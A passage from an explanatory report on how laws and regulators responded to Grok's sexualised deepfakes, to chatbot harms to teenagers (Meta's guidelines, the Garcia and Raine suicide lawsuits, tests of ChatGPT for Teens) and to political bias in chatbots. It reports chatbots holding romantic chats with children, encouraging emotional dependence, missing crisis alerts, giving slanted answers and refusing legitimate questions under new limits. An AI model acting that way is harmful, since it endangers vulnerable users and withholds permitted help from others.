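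The rules on illegal content in Britain's Online Safety Act cover only material that users share with each other or find through a search. Ofcom can therefore investigate how X handled an illegal picture that Grok posted there, but it can't investigate the making of the same picture in the Grok app if the user doesn't share it.

### X's risk reports

The European Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks that Grok created, and whether it submitted the special risk report that the Digital Services Act requires before a launch with a critical impact on risk (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

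Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but still rated its spread on X as low risk. Vergnolle also examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X, and concluded that Grok is either part of X or a related system, so X should have assessed it. The Commission has yet to rule on this. If X argued that Grok is a separate product and the Commission agreed, a platform could avoid assessing a risky feature by assigning it to a sister company.

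The Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X*. The Commission has been under pressure from the US government, which is backing Musk's challenge to a separate €120 million fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

### Privacy law and consumer law

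Canada's privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, took about five months to conclude that xAI had broken the law by launching the image tool without adequate safeguards. The company promised to look for abusive images itself instead of waiting for complaints. But as Mullick (2026) noted in *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images*, Dufresne can't fine the company or force it to change anything. Ofcom and the European Commission can impose large fines, and both were still investigating in the autumn.

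Privacy law treats a photograph of an identifiable person as personal data, so a company needs a lawful reason to process it. Privacy regulators can therefore examine pictures made in the app, which Ofcom's online safety powers don't cover, without having to decide whether the pictures are pornographic. Irish and British regulators are investigating on this basis, and Italy's privacy authority warned that such images could seriously breach EU data protection law, according to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*.

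American officials began with a letter to xAI from 35 attorneys general of both parties, including those of Utah, Kansas and New York. They demanded that the company end Grok's ability to make these sexualised images and let every X user decide whether Grok may edit their content. The letter had no legal force, and ten months later two of the signatories, the Democratic attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon, sued.

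Both states, like Baltimore before them, accuse the companies of misleading consumers about their safeguards. X's rules prohibited intimate images shared without consent, and people may have posted family photographs because they trusted those rules. Under this theory, a state doesn't have to prove that each picture was illegal. It also helps the states avoid Section 230, the US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, because they are suing over the companies' own promises. Baltimore also argues that Grok creates the pictures itself rather than just carrying other people's material.

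Baltimore accuses the companies of breaking their promises, but it quotes assurances about the "spicy" mode from a website outside their usual domains, and the companies may deny that the site was theirs. Suing over broken promises also gives companies a reason to promise less, since that makes them harder to accuse of deception. Oregon partly avoids this problem by arguing that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, whatever the companies had promised.

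Virginia can seek up to $2,500 for each wilful violation and Oregon up to $25,000, according to Popular AI. For 1,000 violations, the maximum would be $2.5 million in Virginia and $25 million in Oregon, which SpaceX could easily afford. The total depends on what a court counts as one violation, and Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unfair tactic counted separately. When SpaceX prepared to sell shares to the public, it put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million, according to Clubic. A court order could matter more than the penalties, because it could require specific safeguards and apply for years.

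### The Take It Down Act

The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including an image made with AI. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the image shows an adult and three if it shows a minor. This part of the law took effect in May 2025, so it already applied when Grok's pictures spread. But it targets people who publish knowingly, and it is unclear how that would apply to a picture that a chatbot posts automatically.

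Since May 2026 the Act has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Free-speech groups object that this deadline will lead platforms to delete lawful pictures to be safe.

The Act would have helped only some of the people in Grok's pictures. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so it usually wouldn't apply to a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini. Platforms don't have to remove a picture until somebody finds it and complains, and the Act doesn't prohibit making one in private.

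### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU's ban, added to its AI Act, took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or depicting that person in a sexual act, unless that person has explicitly consented. A further clause covers child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

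General-purpose image generators can stay on the market if they have adequate technical safeguards, according to Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026). What counts as adequate is still unsettled. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban's reference to intimate parts also leaves some doubt about whether it covers bikini pictures, which made up much of the Grok scandal.

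On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still available in the EU (NewsIreland.EU, 2026, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*). One day is too short to judge any law, but much enforcement work remains.

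### Would the older laws have been enough?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or should have enforced the ones it had. The Digital Services Act already required X to assess Grok's risks before launching the image features and to reduce any it found. If the Commission had objected to X leaving Grok out of its annual reports, X might have had to examine the danger before December 2025. Vergnolle argues that if regulators can't impose consequences in a case that involves sexual images of children, they will struggle even more with disinformation or addictive design.

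The argument is convincing for pictures that appeared on X, though a risk report helps only if somebody challenges it. X rated CSAM as low risk, which shows how little a company's own assessment may achieve. The argument is weaker for the Grok app and small nudification websites, because the duties Vergnolle describes apply to very large platforms. A ban on the tool can reach those services if regulators can find and punish whoever runs them.

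Britain closed part of the gap in its law by making users liable. Since 6 February 2026 it has been illegal there to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to ask for one, even if nobody shares it. Police can therefore pursue someone who uses the Grok app to undress a classmate in a photo, but only if they learn that the image exists.

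## How did harm to teenagers and vulnerable users change chatbots?

Teenagers' conversations with chatbots are private, unlike the pictures Grok posted publicly, which researchers could count. Outsiders usually learn about harmful conversations from a leaked document or from chat logs that parents find after a death. Lawsuits, publicity, product changes and new laws followed such discoveries in 2025 and 2026, in varying order, and some of the changes haven't worked well.

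### Meta's chatbot standards

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, Meta's internal guidelines for what its chatbots could say. The guidelines allowed a chatbot to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child and to praise a child's looks, but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved them.

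Meta's written policy was itself at fault, whereas xAI had a strict policy but its safeguards failed. A Meta chatbot that flirted with a child might therefore have been following the rules. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. This is unusually clear evidence that publicity, or the prospect of it, caused a change. Meta called the examples errors that contradicted its real policies. That explanation is hard to reconcile with so many approvals, although the document ran to more than 200 pages and some approvers may not have read every example.

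Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. The complaint suggests a commercial motive for loose rules in general, but it doesn't show who wrote the passages about children.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to AI companies later that month. Meta then said it would train its chatbots not to talk to teenagers about self-harm, eating disorders or romance. Common Sense Media found that Meta AI's safety systems regularly failed when teenagers were in crisis and wanted the product rebuilt. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it prepared a version with parental controls.

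The suspension came shortly before a trial in New Mexico, which had sued Meta over child safety. The state filed internal messages in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots for minors, and it said Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls for the chatbots. Meta accused the state of quoting selectively. In March a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million, but the case was mainly about sexual exploitation on Facebook and Instagram, so the verdict is a poor guide to liability for chatbots.

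### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia sued its maker, Character Technologies, in a federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14. She alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into an emotionally and sexually abusive relationship, as the radio station KPUG reported. In her complaint, she blamed design choices: characters that behaved like real people, sexual conversations with minors, weak age checks, and no effective response when a child talked about self-harm. She also sued the two founders and Google, which had hired them and licensed the company's technology.

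Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because the chatbot's words were protected speech. Courts had rejected earlier claims that songs or a role-playing game caused a suicide. The company also relied on its users' right to hear what the characters said. If a court accepts this argument, a family can sue only over the few kinds of speech that the Constitution leaves unprotected, and laws that restrict chatbots become harder to defend.

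In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case continue. She allowed the company to invoke its users' rights but said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed.

Under that distinction, a missing age check is clearly part of the product, and a character's opinion about religion is clearly speech. A trained tendency to flirt is harder to classify because the company designed it but users encounter it only as words. No higher court will rule on the question in this case because Garcia, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, as did families in several other states. The terms are confidential, and the trial judge's preliminary ruling doesn't bind other courts.

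### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in a California state court on 26 August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent on it by remembering what they said, expressing empathy and agreeing with them, and that the company cut safety testing short to launch before a Google product. According to the complaint, OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but the company did not end the conversations or alert his parents.

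In October 2025, the family amended its complaint to allege that OpenAI's written instructions had first required the model to refuse discussions of suicide, but later required it to stay in the conversation. The family argues that OpenAI made this change to keep users engaged. There is also a clinical argument for the change, because a flat refusal can leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to. Internal documents from that time would help a jury choose between these explanations.

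OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It says ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used it, and that he broke its terms, which require parental permission for minors and forbid using the product for self-harm. The number of warnings is not much of a defence, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue a harmful conversation. The argument about terms is also weak, because OpenAI didn't verify parental permission when a teenager signed up.

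The Raine case was still pending in March 2026. Its claims resemble Garcia's, but a California court can decide the speech and product questions for itself. Since January 2026, California law has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. OpenAI can still dispute causation, which is hard to prove when a person had several reasons for despair.

Seven more lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 concerned suicides and mental health crises, mostly among adults, whom protections for teenagers don't cover.

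### Which events changed the products?

| Date | Change | What came before it | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Meta deletes rules that allowed romantic chat with children | Questions from Reuters | Strong: Meta confirmed the order of events |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI adds parental controls to ChatGPT | Raine lawsuit | Fairly strong: OpenAI promised them within days |
| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Lawsuits, press reports, regulators' questions | Strong for the press and regulators, whom it cited |
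| February to April 2026 | OpenAI widens its criteria for telling the police | School shooting in Canada | Strong: OpenAI told Canadian officials about the change |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens | Lawsuits, new state laws, a federal inquiry | Mostly timing |
| 30 October 2026 | OpenAI announces limits on weapons information | Lawsuits over violence | Mostly timing |

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded in a statement that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. A week later it promised parental controls within a month. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened its chatbot inquiry later, on 11 September, so the inquiry can't have prompted that promise.

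On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for teenagers and limited them to two hours a day until it took effect. The company explained that reporters and regulators had asked how such chat affects teenagers even when content filters work perfectly. This explanation treated the conversation itself as a possible danger, which went further than admitting to faulty filters. Character.AI's chief executive said minors made up less than 10% of users, so the ban put less of its business at risk than it would have at a company with mostly young customers.

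ChatGPT for Teens applies stricter default settings to people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom OpenAI's age prediction system identifies as under 18. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chatbot must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Teenagers and parents can set quiet hours when the chatbot is unavailable.

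### What the law requires, and what the FTC asked

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations, but not bots used only for customer service. An operator must say that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish and follow a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them to take a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit images. From July 2027, operators must report their crisis referrals to the state each year. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

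New York's law, in force since November 2025, has similar rules on suicidal thoughts and requires reminders for adults too. The state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day in penalties.

The first product changes came before these laws, which require less than some companies had already done. OpenAI introduced break reminders in August 2025, two months before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the same day because he feared it could ban minors from chatbots altogether. About two weeks later, Character.AI announced that it would ban minors from open-ended chat. SB 243 therefore mostly makes the leading companies' existing promises enforceable, though it may require more of small operators that had promised nothing.

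The FTC sent its orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they made money from engagement, designed and approved characters, tested for harm before and after launch, enforced age limits and used personal data from conversations. The FTC issued the orders for a study, without accusing any company of breaking the law, but the companies must answer, and the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. Such studies can take years; the FTC began one on social media and video streaming in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

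By early 2026 the FTC had published no findings from its chatbot study. In February it removed one legal obstacle to age checks by saying it would not enforce a children's privacy law against companies that collected data solely to check ages, provided they protected the data and then deleted it. The inquiry may already have had an effect without producing any penalties, since Character.AI cited regulators' questions when it announced its ban.

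### Does ChatGPT for Teens work?

Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT on teenage accounts before the August launch and ran the same prompts again afterwards. Its report, *ChatGPT for Teens*, covers more than 4,000 prompts and rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18.

ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch, and expert reviewers thought much of its mental health advice was sound. But it still played out violent scenes in the first person, which OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid, and told a tester who worried about using it too much, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

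Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts called for a crisis resource. There were 201 of them.

| Share of replies to those prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Offered any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

Some changes were larger than the averages suggest. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression and rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also nearly stopped asking questions, such as whether the teenager was in immediate danger. The share of replies ending with a question fell from 28% before the launch to 2% afterwards.

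The testers can't show that the teen version caused these declines. They ran the two rounds one after the other, and OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default models on 6 August, during the first round. They also didn't measure how consistently different testers scored the same reply. Anyone deciding what OpenAI should fix would need to know whether the teen settings or a new model made the hotline disappear.

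OpenAI tells linked parents when it detects a serious risk to their child. The testers created more than a dozen linked accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for up to an hour, and no parent received an alert. OpenAI later said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work, but some of the test accounts had been linked for longer. In tests that lasted weeks, parents received four alerts. One of these, from before the launch, arrived three days after the first crisis-level message. Common Sense Media infers that the system relies on a long history of troubling chats, which would make it likely to miss a teenager's first disclosure.

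Age prediction did no better. Over seven days, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as middle-school homework, and said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the stated age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version. In late October, OpenAI said it had strengthened age prediction and that the system now keeps checking for new signals, so these results may be out of date.

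The testers also saw only two break reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a single chat of more than 150 messages. None appeared when they split three-hour sessions across several chats. If ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot under SB 243, a court may have to decide whether several chats in a row are one continuing interaction.

### Did OpenAI release a weaker model to free users?

OpenAI's safety reports are another way to judge its priorities. In August 2026 it published its first scores for how models behave with under-18s. A score of 1 means that every reply followed the policy. Luna is the smaller of the two models it tested.

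| Under-18 test | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.962 | 0.984 |
| Self-harm | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.937 | 0.927 |
| Gore | 0.832 | 0.867 |
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges | 0.725 | 0.857 |
| Eating disorders | 0.635 | 0.810 |

The next version, GPT-6 Luna, reportedly scored 0.904 on sexual content, and OpenAI still released it to free users. If the two scores are comparable, the share of replies that broke the policy rose sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.6%, in a category that most people would consider essential.

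These scores may not be comparable, because OpenAI warns that its tests and graders change and that readers should generally not compare scores from different reports. In August the section on teenagers was called "Disallowed Content for Users Under-18", but in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on 7 October, the corresponding section is called "Safe Completions for Users Under 18". The new name suggests that the test may have changed too. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same version of the test.

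OpenAI generally explains low scores by saying that it builds these tests from difficult cases, including ones its models had handled badly, so 9.6% would not be the failure rate in ordinary use. It also tests the model without the filters used in ChatGPT. In August the larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored worse than its predecessor on sexual content in the tests for all users, 0.914 against 0.970. OpenAI said a separate filter was meant to stop graphic erotica from reaching anyone, and that it applied further protections to users it believed were under 18.

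That is a reasonable defence if the filter works, and Common Sense Media's tests of sexual roleplay suggest that ChatGPT as a whole was firm in August and September. But those tests ended before the October update. The extra protections also depend on recognising a teenager, which ChatGPT failed to do in the tests with adult accounts. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the share of these same prompts that produce a forbidden reply after the filters have run.

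OpenAI says that its flagship GPT-6 Astra applies limits for under-18s more consistently than GPT-5.6 Sol did, so better protection was technically possible by the autumn. If the Luna figure is right and comparable, OpenAI put cost, speed or some other quality ahead of this score when it chose a model for free users. That wouldn't show that the company was indifferent to the risk.

### When does OpenAI tell the police?

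In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier over violent content but had not told the police. OpenAI had judged that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan. After Canadian ministers demanded an explanation, OpenAI changed its criteria. It said it would have reported the account under the new ones, though nobody can know whether that would have prevented the attack.

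Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes the criteria OpenAI published in April for referring users to law enforcement. OpenAI still looks for an imminent and credible risk to others, but a user no longer has to name a target, a method and a time. Automated systems flag conversations and trained staff review them. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police, to protect users' privacy.

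OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. That is roughly one for every five million of its billion weekly users, so the company is clearly not reporting everyone who writes something violent. But Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many referrals led to an arrest. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027.

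Police in Brazil arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI about ChatGPT conversations in which he allegedly planned to kill his young son. He spent 54 days in custody, and a court order now keeps him away from the boy. His lawyer denies the accusation and says OpenAI supplied only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If the allegation is true, the referral may have saved the boy's life. The replies matter to a fair trial because a chatbot that went along with a fantasy might make it look more like a plan.

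OpenAI announced further limits on 30 October. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their reason for asking, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). Teenagers will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if their questions look harmless. ChatGPT can also end a chat when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such chats, according to *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

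OpenAI has accepted more wrong refusals here to reduce dangerous answers. A historian comparing attacks and a 17-year-old writing a crime novel both lose some help. Much of the information is available elsewhere, so the limits will do little to stop a determined attacker. They may do more to stop someone who drifts towards violence over weeks of conversation, because a search engine doesn't provide the same companionship.

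### What the protections cost

If ChatGPT misclassifies an adult as a teenager, they can confirm their age through Persona, an outside company, but identity checks create records that are valuable to thieves. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a supplier may have exposed the ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had submitted them mostly to prove their age.

OpenAI could reduce this burden by making the teen version less limiting for adults, or by asking Persona for only a yes or no and having the photograph deleted immediately. It could also better protect teenagers' privacy. Common Sense Media found that, with few exceptions, teenagers had the same privacy protections as adults, and that OpenAI used their data for training by default.

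An adult misclassified as a teenager may lose access to explicit fiction or frank answers. Elgan (2026), by contrast, argues in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* that OpenAI knows how to make a less harmful chatbot but withholds it from adults because the harm is profitable. He offers no direct evidence of that motive, and adults have a stronger claim than children to choose for themselves. But OpenAI could let any adult turn on the teen version's break reminders and its ban on implying that the chatbot has feelings, while keeping the rest of the adult version. This option would need no age check and might help some adults whose cases resemble those in the November lawsuits.

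Teenagers who lose access to a chatbot may lose their only confidant. Common Sense Media (2025) reported that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, including emotional support. In the same research, it judged ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI unsafe for mental health support, so the chatbot a teenager loses may have been a poor source of help. Even so, having a poor confidant can be better than having none, and nobody has shown what Character.AI's former teenage users turned to instead.

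Specialised services could fill part of the gap. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) reports that one of the most popular therapy apps posed an unacceptable risk, but that apps built for teenagers' mental health had a safer design. In the organisation's tests, these apps phoned a parent or guardian within 15 minutes of an explicit disclosure.

Alerting a parent isn't always safe, however. One fictional teenager in the ChatGPT tests lived with an abusive father and said he would hurt her if he found out. The testers counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting the father could put a real girl in more danger. Alerts also don't help teenagers whose parents never link an account, and Common Sense Media itself says parental controls don't help most families. A system that could alert a school counsellor or another adult the teenager had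 chosen in advance would help both groups more, though someone would have to check that the chosen adult was safe.

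## Can a chatbot's politics be measured, and can they be changed on purpose?

Political bias is harder to measure than whether a chatbot refers teenagers to a crisis hotline when it should. Psychiatrists could decide in advance which of a teenager's messages called for a hotline, and testers could then count how often ChatGPT named one. No panel could settle what a chatbot should tell an adult who asks whether the United States should keep the death penalty, because people who agree on the facts still disagree about the answer and about what an unbiased one would contain. Academics, journalists and the companies themselves have all tested chatbots for political bias, but their results often conflict, partly because they measured different things.

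### Four meanings of "political bias"

| Meaning | What a biased chatbot would do with the death penalty | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Give only the arguments for abolition | Check each answer for arguments from both sides |
| A preferred conclusion | Give both sides, then recommend abolition | Make the chatbot choose, or judge where its answer ends up |
| Unequal help | Write a full essay for abolition but a few bullet points for keeping the penalty | Send matching requests from each side and compare the replies |
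| Perceived slant | Give an answer that readers think leans left | Ask the readers |

A chatbot can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. If it writes an equally forceful essay for whichever side asks, it helps both sides equally, although each essay is one-sided. If it always lists both sides and then recommends the left's policy, it passes a check for one-sided answers, but few conservatives would call it neutral.

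### What readers perceive

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the political slant of answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions, according to *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025). On 18 of the questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. In one answer that participants judged left-leaning, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote that abolishing the death penalty "promotes fairness", without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

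OpenAI's models seemed the most slanted to readers, about four times as slanted as Google's, and xAI's came second, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). When the researchers told the models to be neutral, readers saw less slant, especially Republicans, and were more satisfied with the answers.

The team repeated the survey with models released by late summer 2025, and this time readers rated Grok the most left-leaning of all, Hall reports in the essay *AI’s Political Architecture*. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest marks for quality to answers they considered unslanted. These readers were judging answers to neutrally worded questions and had not told the chatbot what they thought, so it could not flatter them. That may explain why the results differ from those of the experiments on personal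 quarrels, where people preferred the chatbot that took their side.

Readers can't tell us whether an answer is correct. Hall recalls that in February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more, and Gemini answered that each individual should decide. Such an answer may look balanced even though it is absurd. Surveys on this scale also cost too much to repeat for every new model, so these rankings describe products that are now more than a year old.

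### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, and OpenAI wrote five questions on each, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. The neutral question on immigration is about how the border affects security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the angrily conservative one includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". A grading model then checks each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason.

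OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 on a scale of political bias from 0 (no bias) to 1, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias. Angry questions produced moderate bias, and angry liberal questions produced more than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If, hypothetically, one answer in a hundred were political, up to 1% of those could be biased without contradicting the estimate.

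Anthropic published its test a month later, while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) noted. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a method called paired prompts, in which the company sends a model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair ask for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, and a grading model checks whether the replies match in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't quite equal, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini didn't.

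Newer Claude models have kept up these scores. Claude Opus 4.7 got 95% and Sonnet 4.6 got 96%, according to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). In September 2026, Claude Mythos 5.1 reached 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. Anthropic attributes the gain to fairer handling of requests for funny stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. With scores this close to 100%, the test can no longer show much difference between good models.

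Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's test, though Grok seemed the most left-leaning in a survey from the same year. A chatbot could easily do well on the test and badly on the survey, because the test measures whether it helps both sides equally when they ask, while the survey measured what it said when nobody had asked for either side's view.

### Can a company grade itself?

Hall objects that both companies used their own models as judges. A model with a slant may not recognise it, and he and his colleagues found that AI graders often disagree with what Americans perceive. The public is also unlikely to trust a company's marks for its own product, however careful the work. (Hall discloses that he advises Meta, a competitor of both companies, on unrelated matters.)

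Anthropic tried to answer the first point by having GPT-5 regrade a sample. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. But two models can agree because they share a slant. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found signs of this when it put eight models through role-plays about subjects such as unions and sanctuary cities. Three AI judges scored the replies from −100 (conservative) to 100 (liberal). As a check, the judges also scored an answer that was meant to be balanced, and they gave it 15.5.

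If 15.5 is the real midpoint, all eight models are further right than their raw scores make them look. Seven of them averaged between 25 and 39, which seems clearly left-wing, but Claude's 24.8 is only about 9 points to the left of that midpoint, and Grok's −7.8 is about 23 points to the right. The correction is large enough to matter, but it is rough because it relies on one balanced answer.

Outsiders can at least rerun Anthropic's test, because the company published the questions and the grading instructions. Brookings complained that OpenAI had offered no way to reproduce its test. In April 2026 Anthropic was also working on a wider review with three outside organisations, including a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University.

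Testers also disagree about refusals. OpenAI and Anthropic count an unjustified refusal to discuss politics as a fault, while Brookings treats refusing as a safeguard. Brookings found that only Gemini consistently declined to take its political quizzes. Hall's essay gives a reason to side with the companies. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and many people believe stations responded by avoiding those issues. A chatbot company that cared only about its score for balance could likewise make its chatbot avoid them.

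### The Washington Post test and its replication

In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The figure was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3. Arya belongs to Gab, a right-wing social network that advertises the chatbot's conservative principles. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

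The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 answers per model. If so, each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the gap between Claude and Grok was a single answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is far too large to be due to chance.

The Post had told every model to write at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. A critic then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing the restrictions one after another.

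| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43.3% |
| Replication with the Post's instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Without the instructions or the fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A question was "fringe" if one of its two answers had little support even in its own party. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would say no, so a chatbot that also says no isn't showing a left-wing bias. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. About 11 of the 30 questions appear to have failed this test.

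The replication shows that most of GPT-5.5's 80% came from the way the Post asked. The Post's result is still informative, because people do read short answers, for instance in the summaries above search results, and when GPT-5.5 had room for only one argument, it nearly always picked the left's. The word limit makes a lean more visible, but it also misleadingly makes the lean look like the model's normal behaviour in a longer conversation.

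The critic also found that a milder lean remained. In a stricter scoring of the answers to the mainstream questions, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers showed at least some preference for the left's arguments, although only 21.1% failed to treat the right's seriously. Of Claude's answers, 29.5% showed such a preference, and all of those treated the right's arguments seriously. Judged as a whole, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5% were solidly so, while 81.1% of Claude's were even-handed. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models did this scoring, so Hall's objection to AI judges applies to it too.

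Readers of the replication criticized both methods. One pointed out that counting arguments fails to detect bias in a model that mentions both sides but always chooses the left-wing policy. Another had noticed a different bias, in models' willingness to follow evidence against feminist positions, and wanted tests of whether a model follows evidence equally far in either direction. Neither the Post nor its critic tested that. A third problem is deciding what to aim for, since a model that always takes the exact middle position may just be biased towards centrism.

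The Decoder instead objected that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so giving them equal space would distort the facts. This objection is reasonable for a question about vaccines but much weaker for one about the death penalty, which GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against although most Americans have supported it for decades.

### Does the chatbot adapt to the person asking?

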